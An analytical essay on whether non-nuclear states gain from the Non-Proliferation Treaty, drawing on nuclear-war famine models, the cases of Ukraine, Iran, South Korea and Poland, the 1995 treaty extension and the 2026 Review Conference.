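In 2019 the atmospheric scientist Owen Toon and colleagues modelled a war in which India uses 100 nuclear weapons against cities and Pakistan uses 150. In the model, the explosions and fires kill 50 to 125 million people. The fires also release 16 to 36 million tonnes of soot. Sunlight warms the soot, which rises into the stratosphere, where rain cannot wash it out, and spreads around the world within weeks. Surface sunlight falls by 20 to 35 per cent, the world cools by 2 to 5 °C, and recovery takes more than ten years.

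Lili Xia and colleagues, including Toon, worked out in 2022 what such wars would do to crops, livestock and fisheries. Their scenarios included these four:

| War | Weapons | Soot (million tonnes) | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 15 kilotons | 16 | 52 million | 926 million |
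| India–Pakistan | 250 of 100 kilotons | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| United States–Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

Even in the smallest war, about nine times as many people go without food as die in the attacks. Xia and colleagues assumed that international trade in food would stop, so the last column is not a forecast. In the smallest war the world's crops lose only about 7 per cent of their calories. Farmers feed far more than that to animals, so in principle there would be enough for everyone if people ate less meat and countries kept trading. But governments might restrict trade. Several banned rice exports in 2008 over a much smaller shortage, and prices soared.

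The larger South Asian scenarios also look too big for now. Toon and colleagues expected India and Pakistan to have 400 to 500 warheads between them by 2025. Sood, citing SIPRI, puts each arsenal at 160 to 180. The weapons the two countries have tested yielded about 12 to 45 kilotons, well below the 100 kilotons in the third scenario.

The most serious dispute is about the soot. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the fires from a 100-weapon war and found that most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it, so the effect on the climate was slight. Toon and his collaborators objected that the simulated district contained too little fuel. In 2020 researchers at Livermore, another weapons laboratory, found that the effect on the climate depends largely on how much fuel the burning cities contain. Nobody knows this well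 for Karachi or Delhi, and nobody can test the result, so reasonable estimates of the chance of a serious famine after a small nuclear war could range from quite low to quite high.

### Who is most exposed

Suppose that a small nuclear war between India and Pakistan has a 1 in 500 chance of happening each year, and that its soot would have a one in four chance of causing the famine in the first row of the table. Both figures are guesses. The attacks would then kill an average of 54,000 people a year, and the famine about 128,000. If the famine fell entirely outside the region, bystanders would suffer more than twice as many deaths as the two countries at war. But there are also many more bystanders. *One Year After Pahalgam* (Pervaiz, 2026) puts the population of India and Pakistan at nearly 1.7 billion, so the yearly risk of death would be about 1 in 31,000 for each person there and 1 in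 51,000 for everyone else.

| Kind of state | Example | Main danger from Pakistan's bomb | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival | India | Small attacks every few years, and nuclear attack | Fairly good for the small attacks |
| Neighbour without a quarrel | Nepal | Fallout, refugees and lost trade | Mostly inference |
| Distant power | United States | Less freedom to act, and repeated emergencies to manage | Good, but few American lives at stake |
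| Food importer | Ghana | Famine after a nuclear war | Disputed |

A new nuclear state's rival is the most exposed, since it faces both the smaller attacks and all the dangers of a nuclear war. The defenders' premise that new arsenals endanger neighbours most is therefore roughly right about rivals but too broad about neighbours in general. Pakistan's bomb has made little visible difference to Nepal, which borders India and has no quarrel with Pakistan. India, the state most exposed to Pakistan's bomb, had a bomb of its own, so it was not a non-nuclear state holding back under the NPT.

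The famine studies give Ghana a better reason to care about proliferation than the neighbour argument does, because a nuclear war could cause hunger in Ghana even if it had no enemies. They give it an even stronger reason to care about existing arsenals. In the table, a war between the United States and Russia leaves about 21 times as many people without food as the smallest South Asian war, so a new pair of small nuclear rivals would have to be about 21 times as likely to fight to be as dangerous to a food importer.

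## Whether limits protect states whose rivals already have nuclear weapons

The NPT does not remove existing arsenals, so a non-nuclear state that keeps its promise not to build nuclear weapons can still be threatened by an enemy that has them. Since 2014, nuclear-armed states have gone to war with two such countries, Ukraine and Iran. None has gone to war with South Korea, Japan or Poland, which also have nuclear-armed enemies but which the United States has promised to defend.

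### Ukraine and the Budapest Memorandum

The Soviet weapons left in Ukraine in 1991 made up the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal, though Moscow kept the launch codes for the long-range missiles. Ukraine gave the weapons up in return for the Budapest Memorandum, which it signed with Russia, the United States and Britain in December 1994.

Russia, the United States and the United Kingdom promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders and not to use force against it, but they did not promise to defend it. If Ukraine faced nuclear aggression, they would ask the UN Security Council to act, where Russia has a veto. Russia broke its promise in Crimea and eastern Ukraine in 2014, and again with the full-scale invasion of 2022.

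Russia has also used its nuclear arsenal to keep other countries from helping Ukraine. SWP argues that Russian nuclear threats shield a conventional war of aggression and make it possible. The threats continued during the NPT review conference in spring 2026, when Russia tested a new intercontinental missile and rehearsed the use of tactical nuclear weapons with Belarus.

It is hard to tell how well Russia's nuclear threats worked. A Brookings lecture (2023) mentions a perception that they kept NATO out of the war and limited the weapons it sent. But NATO might have stayed out anyway, since Ukraine is not a member. Western governments also later sent tanks, long-range missiles and fighter aircraft that they had at first refused, so the threats may have delayed help more than they prevented it.

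Many people conclude that Ukraine should have kept its nuclear weapons, as Mearsheimer urged in 1993, but this argument fits Russia's 2022 invasion better than its 2014 seizure of Crimea. In 2022 Russian troops drove towards Kyiv, and a government about to lose its capital can make a believable nuclear threat. Crimea fell almost without fighting, and even Waltz conceded that nuclear weapons do not protect disputed land. They also do not always keep an enemy from crossing a border. In 2024 Ukraine, which had none, sent troops into Russia's Kursk region.

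The opposite view is that Ukraine never had a deterrent to give up and could not have afforded to create one. It had a factory that built long-range missiles, but Brookings points out that the country lacked plants to produce weapons-grade uranium or plutonium. It would have had to build those plants and its own command system in a decade when its economy roughly halved. It also depended on Russia for reactor fuel and on Western governments for aid, and they all wanted the weapons gone.

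Ukraine would also have had to survive the years before its weapons worked. If it had needed five years to take control of them, and the chance of a Russian attack had been 10 per cent each year, the chance of an attack before the deterrent was ready would have been 41 per cent. At 2 per cent a year, it would have been about 10 per cent, which might have been worth risking. Mearsheimer thought Russia would not dare to attack, but this cannot be tested. A working Ukrainian deterrent probably would have prevented the invasion of 2022, but it is much less likely that Ukraine could have got one.

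### The attacks on Iran

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran was not complying with its non-proliferation obligations, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States joined in. Together they bombed Iran's main nuclear sites in a twelve-day war. On 28 February 2026 they attacked again and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In June 2026 Iran and the United States signed a preliminary deal to end that war, according to Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026), but fighting resumed in July.

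The United States and several of its allies defended the 2026 war as a way of enforcing the NPT against a state that was seeking the bomb. Their best evidence was Iran's stockpile of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which the IAEA puts at 440.9 kilograms, according to *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, an Associated Press report carried by Naharnet. Iran's power reactor at Bushehr runs on uranium enriched to 4.5 per cent, while weapons-grade uranium is about 90 per cent. The IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, has said that the stockpile could be enough for as many as ten bombs, but that Iran did not have one.

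Iran and many other governments replied that two nuclear-armed states had unlawfully attacked a state without nuclear weapons. Critics added that the attackers had bombed declared plants where, SWP notes, inspectors had found no sign that Iran was diverting material to weapons. One of the attackers, Israel, has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The 2025 strikes, which hit nuclear sites, are easier to justify as enforcement than the strikes that began the 2026 war. Naharnet lists the February 2026 targets as command posts, air defences, missile and drone sites, and airfields. SWP accepts that a targeted strike on a military nuclear programme may be justified as a last resort and may even strengthen the treaty. It argues that wars of choice weaken the treaty, because states that expect great powers to ignore the rules have more reason to want a bomb.

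The NPT does not promise its members protection from attack, so bombing Iran did not violate it. But membership did not keep Iran safe, and a government deciding whether to stay in the treaty will care about its safety as well as the treaty's wording.

Iran had also taken the dangerous course of stopping just short of a bomb. In 2005 its former president Rafsanjani, whom Brookings quotes, argued that the ability to enrich uranium was enough because "our neighbors will be able to draw the proper conclusions". A state that does this hopes to get some of a bomb's deterrent value without provoking an attack, but Iran alarmed its enemies and could not deter them.

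Some Iranians conclude that their country should have built the bomb, as North Korea did. Iran's history also supports staying further from a bomb. Under a 2015 agreement with six powers, Iran limited enrichment so tightly that it would have needed about a year to make enough material for one weapon. Neither Israel nor the United States bombed Iran while the agreement held. But restraint protected Iran only while the United States chose to honour the agreement. Washington left in 2018, although Brookings judges that the agreement was working well, and Iran then rebuilt its programme.

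### Where Iran's membership and inspections stand

At the end of 2026 Iran is still a party to the NPT but allows very little inspection. Since June 2025 IAEA inspectors have visited only Bushehr, most recently in September 2026. They have had no access to the bombed sites, and the agency cannot say what has happened to the enriched uranium, which it would normally check every month. In June 2025 Iran also told the agency about an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to make their first visit on the day the bombing began, but they have never seen the plant, and the agency does not know exactly where it is.

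In June 2026 the IAEA's board responded to Iran's refusal by again finding it in non-compliance. On 9 September the board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Russia and China voted against and can veto any action in the Council. Iran's ambassador told the board that damage from the strikes made safe access "materially impossible". *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* (Rahman, 2026) reports that on 29 November the head of Iran's nuclear agency set another condition for inspections, that the IAEA first condemn the attacks.

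Safeguards carry an extra risk for a state whose enemies are able and willing to bomb it. Inspections in Argentina reassured Brazil, but inspections in Iran could also give Israel and the United States information for choosing targets. Their intelligence services would know much of it anyway. Iran has asked the International Atomic Energy Agency to keep its information confidential, and complained in the same letter that the United States was offering up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme.

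Vetogate's *Iranian Parliamentary Proposal to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2026) reports that Iranian politicians disagree about leaving the treaty. In September one member of parliament filed an urgent proposal to withdraw, arguing that membership now brought only harm. Another replied that senior officials had ruled this out, and that Iran should leave only if it already had a nuclear weapon, because even discussing withdrawal could harm Iran. In the second view, membership serves as cover until a bomb is ready, which is roughly what Israel accuses Iran of.

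Pressure on Iran to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty grew in November. The Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that appoints the supreme leader, called a review of membership an "unavoidable necessity" (Naharnet, *Clerics say Iran should consider withdrawal from nuclear treaty*, 2026). On 23 November a member of parliament said that withdrawal bills were already registered and that his colleagues were willing to pass them (Tserkovny, *Iran's Parliament Ready to Formalise Withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty*, 2026). But the decision rests with the National Security Council and ultimately the supreme leader. The council's head said in November that Iran had not decided whether to change its nuclear doctrine, and the government still promises to resume inspections when conditions allow.

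### Saudi Arabia's hedge

The bombing destroyed much of Iran's nuclear programme, but it also deprived Iran's neighbours of their best evidence about what remained. That loss matters most to Saudi Arabia, whose crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, has openly promised to match any nuclear capability Iran achieves.

Saudi Arabia is keeping its nuclear options open without starting a weapons programme. It has begun a civilian nuclear programme and has not given up the right to enrich uranium. In 2023, according to Brookings, it was also refusing the fuller inspections of the Additional Protocol. Brookings thought Saudi Arabia was many years from being able to build a bomb and would struggle to find a country willing to sell it the necessary plants.

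Saudi Arabia's 2025 defence pact with Pakistan may be a quicker substitute for a bomb of its own. The pact envisages joint deterrence, according to SWP, and its vagueness about Pakistan's nuclear weapons could be useful, because Iran has to allow for their use while Pakistan commits to very little. But the vagueness also makes the pact a weak guarantee. Pakistan built its arsenal against India, and two years before the pact, Brookings doubted that Pakistan would help the Saudis get a bomb. The pact did not keep Saudi Arabia out of the 2026 war, which it has joined on the American side.

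### South Korea and Japan

South Korea kept its promise under the NPT, but North Korea, its main enemy, left the treaty and built nuclear weapons. Brookings calls disarming North Korea a "lost cause". The North now has tactical nuclear weapons that it threatens to use first against the South, and missiles that can reach the United States. The missiles matter to South Koreans because an American president who defended Seoul might now be putting Los Angeles at risk.

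In August 2026 Gallup Korea asked 1,001 adults in South Korea whether their country should have nuclear weapons. Sputnik's *Poll: Over 60% of South Koreans Support Having Nuclear Weapons* (2026) reports that 65 per cent were in favour and 30 per cent against. Kim's *65% of the Public Say South Korea Should Arm Itself with Nuclear Weapons* (2026) reports that support was higher among conservatives, but that 60 per cent of the governing Democratic Party's supporters were also in favour. An earlier survey by KEI (2026), an American institute that studies Korea, found 68 per cent in favour if North Korea's programme continued.

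People who would help make the decision are much more cautious. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, surveyed officials, members of parliament, academics and executives in South Korea and Japan. Dang (2026), in *Japan, South Korea not for nuclear weapons*, reports that 75 per cent of the South Koreans and nearly 80 per cent of the Japanese either opposed their country acquiring nuclear weapons or were unsure. They have probably thought more about the drawbacks. For South Korea, Brookings lists damage to the American alliance, Chinese penalties and the loss of foreign nuclear cooperation, which matters because the country gets 30 per cent of its electricity from reactors.

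South Korea's government says it does not intend to build nuclear weapons, and President Lee Jae-myung still wants a Korean peninsula without them. But the United States now lets South Korea enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel for civilian use. In May 2026 South Korea also announced a plan for at least three nuclear-powered submarines, the first to enter service in the late 2030s. The submarines will carry conventional weapons, and none of this involves designing a warhead, but SWP notes that the new skills and plants would shorten the time South Korea needed to make one.

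SWP sees no sign that Japan plans to use its enrichment and reprocessing plants for weapons. The Japanese government declared in 1967 that it would not possess or make nuclear weapons. Perry World House's *East Asia’s Nuclear Drift* reports that most Japanese still oppose a national bomb, but KEI found the public closely divided on nuclear armament. The results may depend a good deal on how the question is worded. USALI's *Talking Points* describes growing support for nuclear sharing, in which an ally's pilots train to deliver American bombs that stay under American control until a war.

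Doubt about American protection drives much of this debate. *Why U.S. Allies in Asia Are Chasing Nuclear Energy*, from the American think tank CFR, reports that the United States diverted parts of a missile-defence system promised to South Korea to the Middle East. In the CSIS survey, Japanese respondents who favoured a bomb worried mainly about America's long-term commitment, while South Koreans who favoured one worried mainly about North Korea.

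### Poland and other European states

Russia's war has started a similar debate in Europe. In March 2025 Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament that the country should pursue the most modern capabilities, including nuclear ones. According to SWP, politicians in government and opposition in Poland, Finland, Sweden and Germany are considering whether their countries might need nuclear options that do not depend on the United States or France.

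So far their governments have looked to their allies' existing nuclear arsenals for more protection. Poland, Germany, Sweden and six other countries have joined a French initiative that offers consultations, joint exercises and visits by French nuclear-capable aircraft. France keeps sole control of its weapons. Some NATO members near Russia also want their own aircraft and crews certified to carry American nuclear bombs, but don't want to store the bombs on their territory. SWP has found no evidence that the European states debating a bomb have made technical preparations for one.

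| State | Nuclear-armed enemy | Outside protection | Talk of a bomb | Technical position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Russia | Western arms, but no guarantee | Some | No plants to make bomb material |
| Iran | Israel, United States | None | Open debate about leaving the NPT | Enough enriched uranium for perhaps ten bombs, if it survived the strikes |
| Saudi Arabia | None yet, but fears Iran | American support and the pact with Pakistan | Promise to match Iran | Many years away in 2023 |
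| South Korea | North Korea | American guarantee | Two thirds of the public in favour | Gaining the right to enrich and reprocess |
| Japan | China, North Korea, Russia | American guarantee | Growing, mostly about nuclear sharing | Has had the necessary plants for years |
| Poland | Russia | NATO and the French initiative | Politicians discuss it | No known preparation |

Polls on public support for nuclear weapons are a poor guide to which country might build them next. Among the American allies in the table, Japan could probably do so fastest, yet its public is much less supportive than South Korea's. New enrichment and reprocessing plants are a better warning, though a government can have genuine civilian reasons for building them.

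### Whether looser limits would make these states safer

A threatened state might want an exemption from the NPT for itself alone. Looser limits would also allow its neighbours to acquire nuclear weapons, and the effect on its security would depend on which side those neighbours took.

Iran would probably be worse off if it built nuclear weapons. They might deter two distant enemies, Israel and the United States, but Saudi Arabia has promised to get them too, so Iran could face a new nuclear arsenal across the Gulf. Turkey might also reconsider its non-nuclear status, although Brookings thought this unlikely because Turkey sees Iran more as a rival for influence than as a military threat.

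The states near Ukraine that are likely to build nuclear weapons if limits are loosened, such as Poland and Germany, are mostly its friends, and their weapons could make Russia more cautious. But those weapons would not necessarily protect Ukraine, and looser limits would also make it easier for Russia to arm Belarus. Being allowed to build its own bomb would help Ukraine little at first, because it has no plants to make the nuclear material and Russia would have strong reason to strike before Ukraine could build them. Taiwan has the same problem with China. It gave up its sensitive nuclear plants long ago, and Brookings expects that China would almost certainly respond to a weapons programme with force.

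South Korea can rely on an American guarantee or build its own bomb. Suppose that its yearly risk of a major war with the North would be 2 per cent without protection, and 0.2 per cent with either its own bomb or a completely credible guarantee. If the guarantee has credibility *g*, on a scale from 0 to 1, the risk is 2 − 1.8*g* per cent. Suppose also that building a bomb would end the guarantee and add *d* percentage points of risk through accidents, an early North Korean attack and new arsenals nearby. South Korea is then safer with the bomb only if 2 − 1.8*g* is greater than 0.2 + *d*, or *g* is less than 1 − *d*/1.8.

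If South Korea armed alone and *d* was 0.45, the bomb would be the safer choice whenever the guarantee's credibility was below 75 per cent. If Japan and others armed too and *d* rose to 1.35, the bomb would be safer only below 25 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the CSIS survey suggests the second case is a real possibility. It found that support for a bomb in either South Korea or Japan could rise quickly if the other built one, perhaps by more than if the United States withdrew troops. Japan's bomb might not threaten South Korea, though, and *d* would then rise less. The comparison also leaves out sanctions, which looser limits would reduce.

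### The treaty or the guarantee

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Ukraine and Georgia all border Russia, were once part of the Soviet Union, and joined the NPT as non-nuclear states. Russia invaded Georgia in 2008 and later Ukraine, neither of which had NATO's guarantee of defence. It has not invaded the three Baltic states, which joined NATO in 2004. NPT membership cannot explain the difference, because all five countries are members. NATO's guarantee probably can, although Russia may also have wanted Ukraine more than it wanted the Baltic states.

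The NPT still helps American allies indirectly, because limits on proliferation make American guarantees easier to believe. North Korea's long-range missiles weakened the American guarantee to South Korea by putting American cities in danger. Every new hostile arsenal that could reach the United States would raise the same doubt among other allies. As long as South Korea relies on American protection, it therefore has good reason to want limits on countries that would never attack it but could threaten the United States.

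That benefit disappears if the United States stops protecting South Korea, which would then face a nuclear-armed enemy while bound by its own promise not to build nuclear weapons. The Korea Times' *Majority of Americans support S. Korea's nuclear-powered submarine project* (2026) reports that 71 per cent of Americans oppose a South Korean bomb. Those Americans are asking South Korea to rely on a guarantee that future American voters could withdraw.

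## What the choices of non-nuclear states show

South Korea has stayed in the NPT for the 23 years since North Korea announced that it was leaving. Its governments may have stayed because they think the treaty makes the country safer, or because they fear losing American protection. The motives for most of what non-nuclear states have done since the 1960s are similarly uncertain. Almost all of them joined the treaty, but many have resisted attempts to make its rules stricter.

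### India and Brazil in the 1960s

India and Brazil belonged to the Geneva committee that negotiated the treaty. In 1965 they and the committee's six other non-aligned members got the General Assembly to endorse the principle that a treaty should balance the obligations of nuclear and non-nuclear states. Neither government thought the final draft did so. India wanted the nuclear powers to stop making weapons as part of the same agreement, and sought, without success, a reliable guarantee against China. Both countries wanted to keep the right to use nuclear explosions for engineering. Brazil also objected that the treaty would make the existing ranking of states permanent.

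India's refusal to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty is only partial evidence against the treaty's defenders, because China, its most powerful rival, already had the bomb and would have kept it. Pakistan later offered several times to join if India did. A state in an assurance game, which prefers to forgo the bomb if its rival does too, would make that offer, but Pakistan also risked little by making it because it could rely on India to refuse.

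Brazil is a harder case for the defenders. It had no nuclear-armed enemy, and its one nuclear rival, Argentina, was also outside the treaty. Both stayed out for decades and eventually reassured each other through mutual inspections, though they should have been eager to join together if mutual restraint were the treaty's main attraction. Brazil seems to have wanted Argentina's restraint, but not enough to accept what it saw as second-class status.

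### Who joined, and when

The order in which states joined the treaty is more informative than the number that joined. Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, used data on 157 countries to estimate what made a state more or less likely to ratify in a given year. A state in a long-running rivalry was 41 per cent less likely to ratify than a similar state without one. Outside Latin America, a state that a superpower had promised to defend was 71 per cent more likely to ratify than one without such a promise.

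The states with the most to gain from a rival's restraint were the slowest to join the treaty, which seems to weaken the neighbour argument. But they also had the most to give up, and in an assurance game the most frightened states are the hardest to reassure. The effect of security guarantees suggests that many governments joined once an ally was already protecting them.

If restraint is mutual, a state should also be more likely to ratify after its neighbours have. Verdier found such a link, but it was weak and passed only the loosest of the usual statistical tests. Some individual cases are more convincing. Sweden's prime minister told the United States in 1963 that Sweden did not want a bomb, but that its decision would depend on whether West Germany got one. In 1990 South Africa asked its neighbours to make the same commitment it was considering, and it joined in 1991, as did Zambia,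 Tanzania and Zimbabwe. Belgium, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany ratified on the same day in May 1975, but they were allies with a shared nuclear inspectorate, so the timing may have had more to do with administrative procedure than with fear of each other. Saudi Arabia is a counterexample, because it joined 18 years after Iran.

Scholars disagree most about the 1990s, when 51 states joined the treaty, up from 28 in the 1980s. Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland (2025), in *A subtle call to greatness*, attribute this increase to the collapse of the Soviet Union, which left governments with no rival superpower to protect them from American demands. They quote an Argentine diplomat, Julio Carasales, who wrote of "strong pressure" from Washington, and a historian who gives international pressure as a main reason Brazil joined. Verdier thinks Argentina, Brazil and nearly all the decade's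 other new members received no threats or rewards beyond those in the treaty itself.

Kaplow (2022), in *Membership*, also doubts that American pressure can explain why the rate of joining rose and fell. He finds that states were more likely to join when they had reason to expect others to comply, for example because inspections were strong and violators faced punishment. This is close to the evidence the defenders' argument needs. Verdier provides some indirect support, since the rate of joining fell by half between 1977 and 1991, when suppliers of nuclear technology were divided and inspections were weak. But governments may have held back then because they trusted their neighbours less, or because they no longer feared being cut off from nuclear supplies. Verdier also found no sign that a larger membership encouraged others to join, whereas Kaplow counts wide membership among the things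 that reassured them.

Some of the growth in the 1990s occurred simply because the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia had broken up into new countries, which had to make the choice for the first time.

### The extension of 1995

The superpowers wanted a permanent treaty in the 1960s, but Italy, Switzerland and others refused to commit permanently while the nuclear powers kept their arsenals. The negotiators settled on 25 years, after which a majority of the members would decide how long to extend the treaty. This gave non-nuclear states a way to press for disarmament, which they gave up in May 1995 when the members made the treaty permanent without conditions or a vote.

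Craig and colleagues describe how the United States achieved this. Only 84 of the 140 members had attended the previous conference, in 1990, and absent states would in effect count against an extension. American officials therefore proposed moving the 1995 conference from Geneva to New York, where more small countries had diplomats. They persuaded several Pacific microstates to join the treaty in time to take part, and the US Department of Energy paid for Palau's representative to fly in. In the end, 174 states attended.

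Washington also put pressure on its opponents. President Clinton sent tough messages to Egypt and Mexico, and his secretary of state pointed out that an American aid package had just saved Mexico's economy from collapse. Venezuela's ambassador resigned when his government dropped its opposition. The United States maintained that the treaty would continue even if the conference reached no agreement, so governments that held out could expect to annoy Washington without gaining anything.

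Not everyone who was there accepts this account. Canada's ambassador, Christopher Westdal, called the idea of a massive power play by the nuclear states "simplistic, unduly cynical, and simply wrong", though Canada had campaigned for the extension and so is unlikely to have felt much pressure itself. South Africa had its own reasons to support a permanent treaty, having just dismantled its bombs, but it also badly needed American investment. One of its delegates asked, "How do you avoid the impression that you caved in?" Because South Africa had both motives, an outsider cannot easily tell whether it yielded to pressure.

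The opponents' proposals are better evidence than the result. Indonesia wanted to renew the treaty for 25 years at a time, Nigeria wanted a single fixed term, and Venezuela wanted five years. None of them proposed letting it lapse at once. They were arguing about what the nuclear powers should do in return for an extension, and they got only more frequent review meetings, a non-binding list of disarmament aims, and the resolution on the Middle East.

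The outcome therefore shows that Washington had great influence over the treaty's terms, but not that non-nuclear states would have been better off without the treaty. If they valued it highly, they would have found it hard to threaten its survival, and Washington would have gotten the terms it wanted more easily, whether or not it pressured them.

### The 2026 Review Conference

Non-nuclear states faced a smaller version of the same choice in May 2026. The Review Conference's draft text shrank from 13 pages to eight. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the five nuclear-weapon states disagreed about much else but worked together to remove specific commitments on their own arsenals. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists the deletions, including criticism of arsenal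 expansion and the principle that a permanent treaty does not mean permanent possession of the weapons. That principle was a direct response to the 1995 bargain.

Non-nuclear states did win one argument, when most delegations kept support for the treaty banning nuclear tests in the text despite a US attempt to remove it. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) describes the number of them that stayed engaged as somewhat encouraging.

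Horovitz and Schneider of SWP take the delegations' readiness to sign such a thin text as evidence that they value the treaty. But the conference president never put the text to a decision, so no government had to accept it formally. Elbahtimy's account of the last day, *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (2026), also reports "widespread indifference" to the draft among many of the treaty's traditional supporters. Six of the more critical states, including Ireland, Brazil and Egypt, said afterwards that many non-nuclear states had shown considerable flexibility and that they had expected more from the nuclear ones. This flexibility could reflect attachment to the treaty or a belief that the text no longer mattered much.

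### Resistance to stricter rules

The treaty's defenders would expect non-nuclear states to welcome better inspections of their neighbours, and many did. By December 2011 the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and lets them visit undeclared sites, was in force in 115 states. But *Nuclear Collisions*, by Miller, Al-Assad and colleagues, reports that more than fifty had not adopted it, including six with significant nuclear activities. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries that makes up a majority of the treaty's members, insists that the protocol must remain voluntary, as do some governments that have accepted it.

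Limits on making nuclear fuel have met more resistance. In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that suppliers stop selling enrichment and reprocessing equipment to any country that did not already have full-scale, working plants. This would have closed the most obvious route from a civilian programme to a bomb. Most non-nuclear states and some suppliers opposed it. A few countries, such as the United Arab Emirates, have agreed not to make nuclear fuel in return for help with reactors, but others that have no plans to enrich uranium still refuse to give up the right to do so.

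In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group tightened its export rules and made the Additional Protocol a condition for buying sensitive technology. The countries that would have to meet the condition had no say in it.

### Four answers to Miller's puzzle

Miller and colleagues ask why non-nuclear states object to rules that keep down the number of nuclear powers, when nearly all of them presumably think the world is safer with fewer. Grotto (2010) takes up the same question in *Why Do States That Oppose Nuclear Proliferation Resist New Nonproliferation Obligations?*

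Non-nuclear-weapon states that resist stricter inspections may be free riding. Suppose that each of six neighbours loses 2 points by accepting stricter inspections and gives each of the others 1 point of reassurance. If all six accept, each gains 5 points and loses 2. A state that refuses while the others accept gains 5 and loses nothing, so each is tempted to refuse. This could explain why some governments have not adopted the Additional Protocol, but not why governments that have adopted it object to making it compulsory, since they have already accepted the inspections and would only gain if their neighbours had to accept them too.

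Anger at unequal burdens fits that behaviour better. More than a hundred states accepted the protocol when it was voluntary, and many objected when the suppliers tried to require it. They also had a recent grievance, because in 2005 the United States had agreed to resume civilian nuclear trade with India, which remained outside the treaty and could choose which of its plants to open to inspectors. At the same time, American diplomats were asking states that had kept their promises to accept more obligations. A government can think a rule would make it safer and still refuse to accept it from countries that exempt themselves and their friends.

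Other governments withhold their consent as leverage. The Arab League said in 2009 that the lack of progress on the Middle East resolution would be an "insurmountable obstacle" to new commitments for many states. The next year, Arab governments refused to accept a final document until the review conference called for a 2012 meeting on a Middle East zone. They got the promise, but the meeting never took place. Since 1995, refusing new rules and blocking final documents have been among the few ways left to put pressure on the nuclear powers without leaving the treaty.

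If states resisted the new rules mainly to gain leverage for disarmament, their resistance should have eased as arsenals shrank. The world's stock of warheads fell by about two thirds between the mid-1980s and 2010, yet Miller and colleagues thought the quarrels were getting worse. This is an imperfect test, because the nuclear powers made the cuts for their own reasons and showed no sign of eliminating their arsenals. Grotto concludes that progress on disarmament may be necessary to win over some countries but would not be enough, because they also object to the new rules on security and economic grounds.

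The last answer is that these governments really believe the rules serve Washington. A Brazilian scholar quoted by Miller and colleagues describes the system as a "politically driven tool in the hands of the United States". If this were the main reason for resisting the rules, America's rivals should resist them and its allies should not. Iran fits that pattern, but South Korea, a US ally, does not. Around 2011, when Washington would not let South Korea reprocess spent fuel, a South Korean journalist complained that his country had become "second class".

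South Korea's case suggests that a government that doubts its neighbours or allies may also want an enrichment or reprocessing plant in case it ever needs a bomb. Miller and colleagues advise Western governments to stop disputing the right to enrich and to argue instead that enrichment makes no economic sense, since fuel is easy to buy. That might persuade a country that only wants electricity, but not one that wants the option of building a bomb.

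Anger seems to best explain the resistance to compulsory inspections, and a wish for insurance seems to explain much of the resistance to limits on fuel-making. Free riding, anger and leverage are all compatible with the claim that non-nuclear states gain most, because a state can gain a great deal from a treaty and still want others to carry more of the burden. The wish for insurance is less compatible with it, because it suggests that some governments doubt the treaty will restrain their neighbours. A sincere belief that the rules mainly serve the United States would be the strongest evidence against the claim, if that belief is correct.

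### What behaviour can and cannot reveal

A government's choice shows at most that it preferred one option to another, given the threats and rewards that came with each. Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty while it depended on Western aid and Russian fuel, and some members may stay only because they fear the penalties for leaving.

It is also hard to know whose opinion a public statement represents. In 1995, Venezuela's ambassador and his government disagreed about what the country should want. Miller and colleagues note that members of the Non-Aligned Movement often endorse its papers and then vote differently on their own, and that the loudest critics among them may not be typical. A foreign ministry that deals with disarmament conferences may resent the treaty while the defence ministry, which worries about the neighbours, is glad of it.

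Some observations would separate the explanations better than membership totals or speeches do.

| Observation | What it would suggest | The record so far |
|---|---|---|
| States join soon after a rival does | They value mutual restraint | A weak statistical link, and a few good cases |
| States join soon after a threat, a loan or a guarantee | Outside pressure or protection decided it | Guarantees speeded joining; scholars dispute the role of pressure |
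| States that have accepted a rule oppose imposing it on others | Anger at compulsion, not free riding | True of the Additional Protocol |
| Resistance eases after steps towards disarmament | They were using consent as leverage | No sign of it by 2010 |
| Members stay after a rival leaves | Something other than the rival's promise keeps them in | South Korea and Japan stayed after North Korea left |
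| Secret defence papers favour joining | The security gain was real | Known for only some countries |

Even the timing of accessions can mislead, because rivals may join around the same time by chance. If half of all states had joined in the first three years for reasons unrelated to their rivals, both states in about a quarter of rival pairs would have joined in that period. Pairs that joined late and close together, such as Argentina and Chile in 1995, are therefore more informative, but American pressure peaked in those years and could have led both to join.

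None of these tests can show who gains *most*. They could establish that Sweden was better off with the treaty than without it, but not whether Sweden gained more than the United States, because a government's signature doesn't indicate how much it gains. A better measure would be how much a state would give up to keep the treaty, but governments have rarely had to reveal this.

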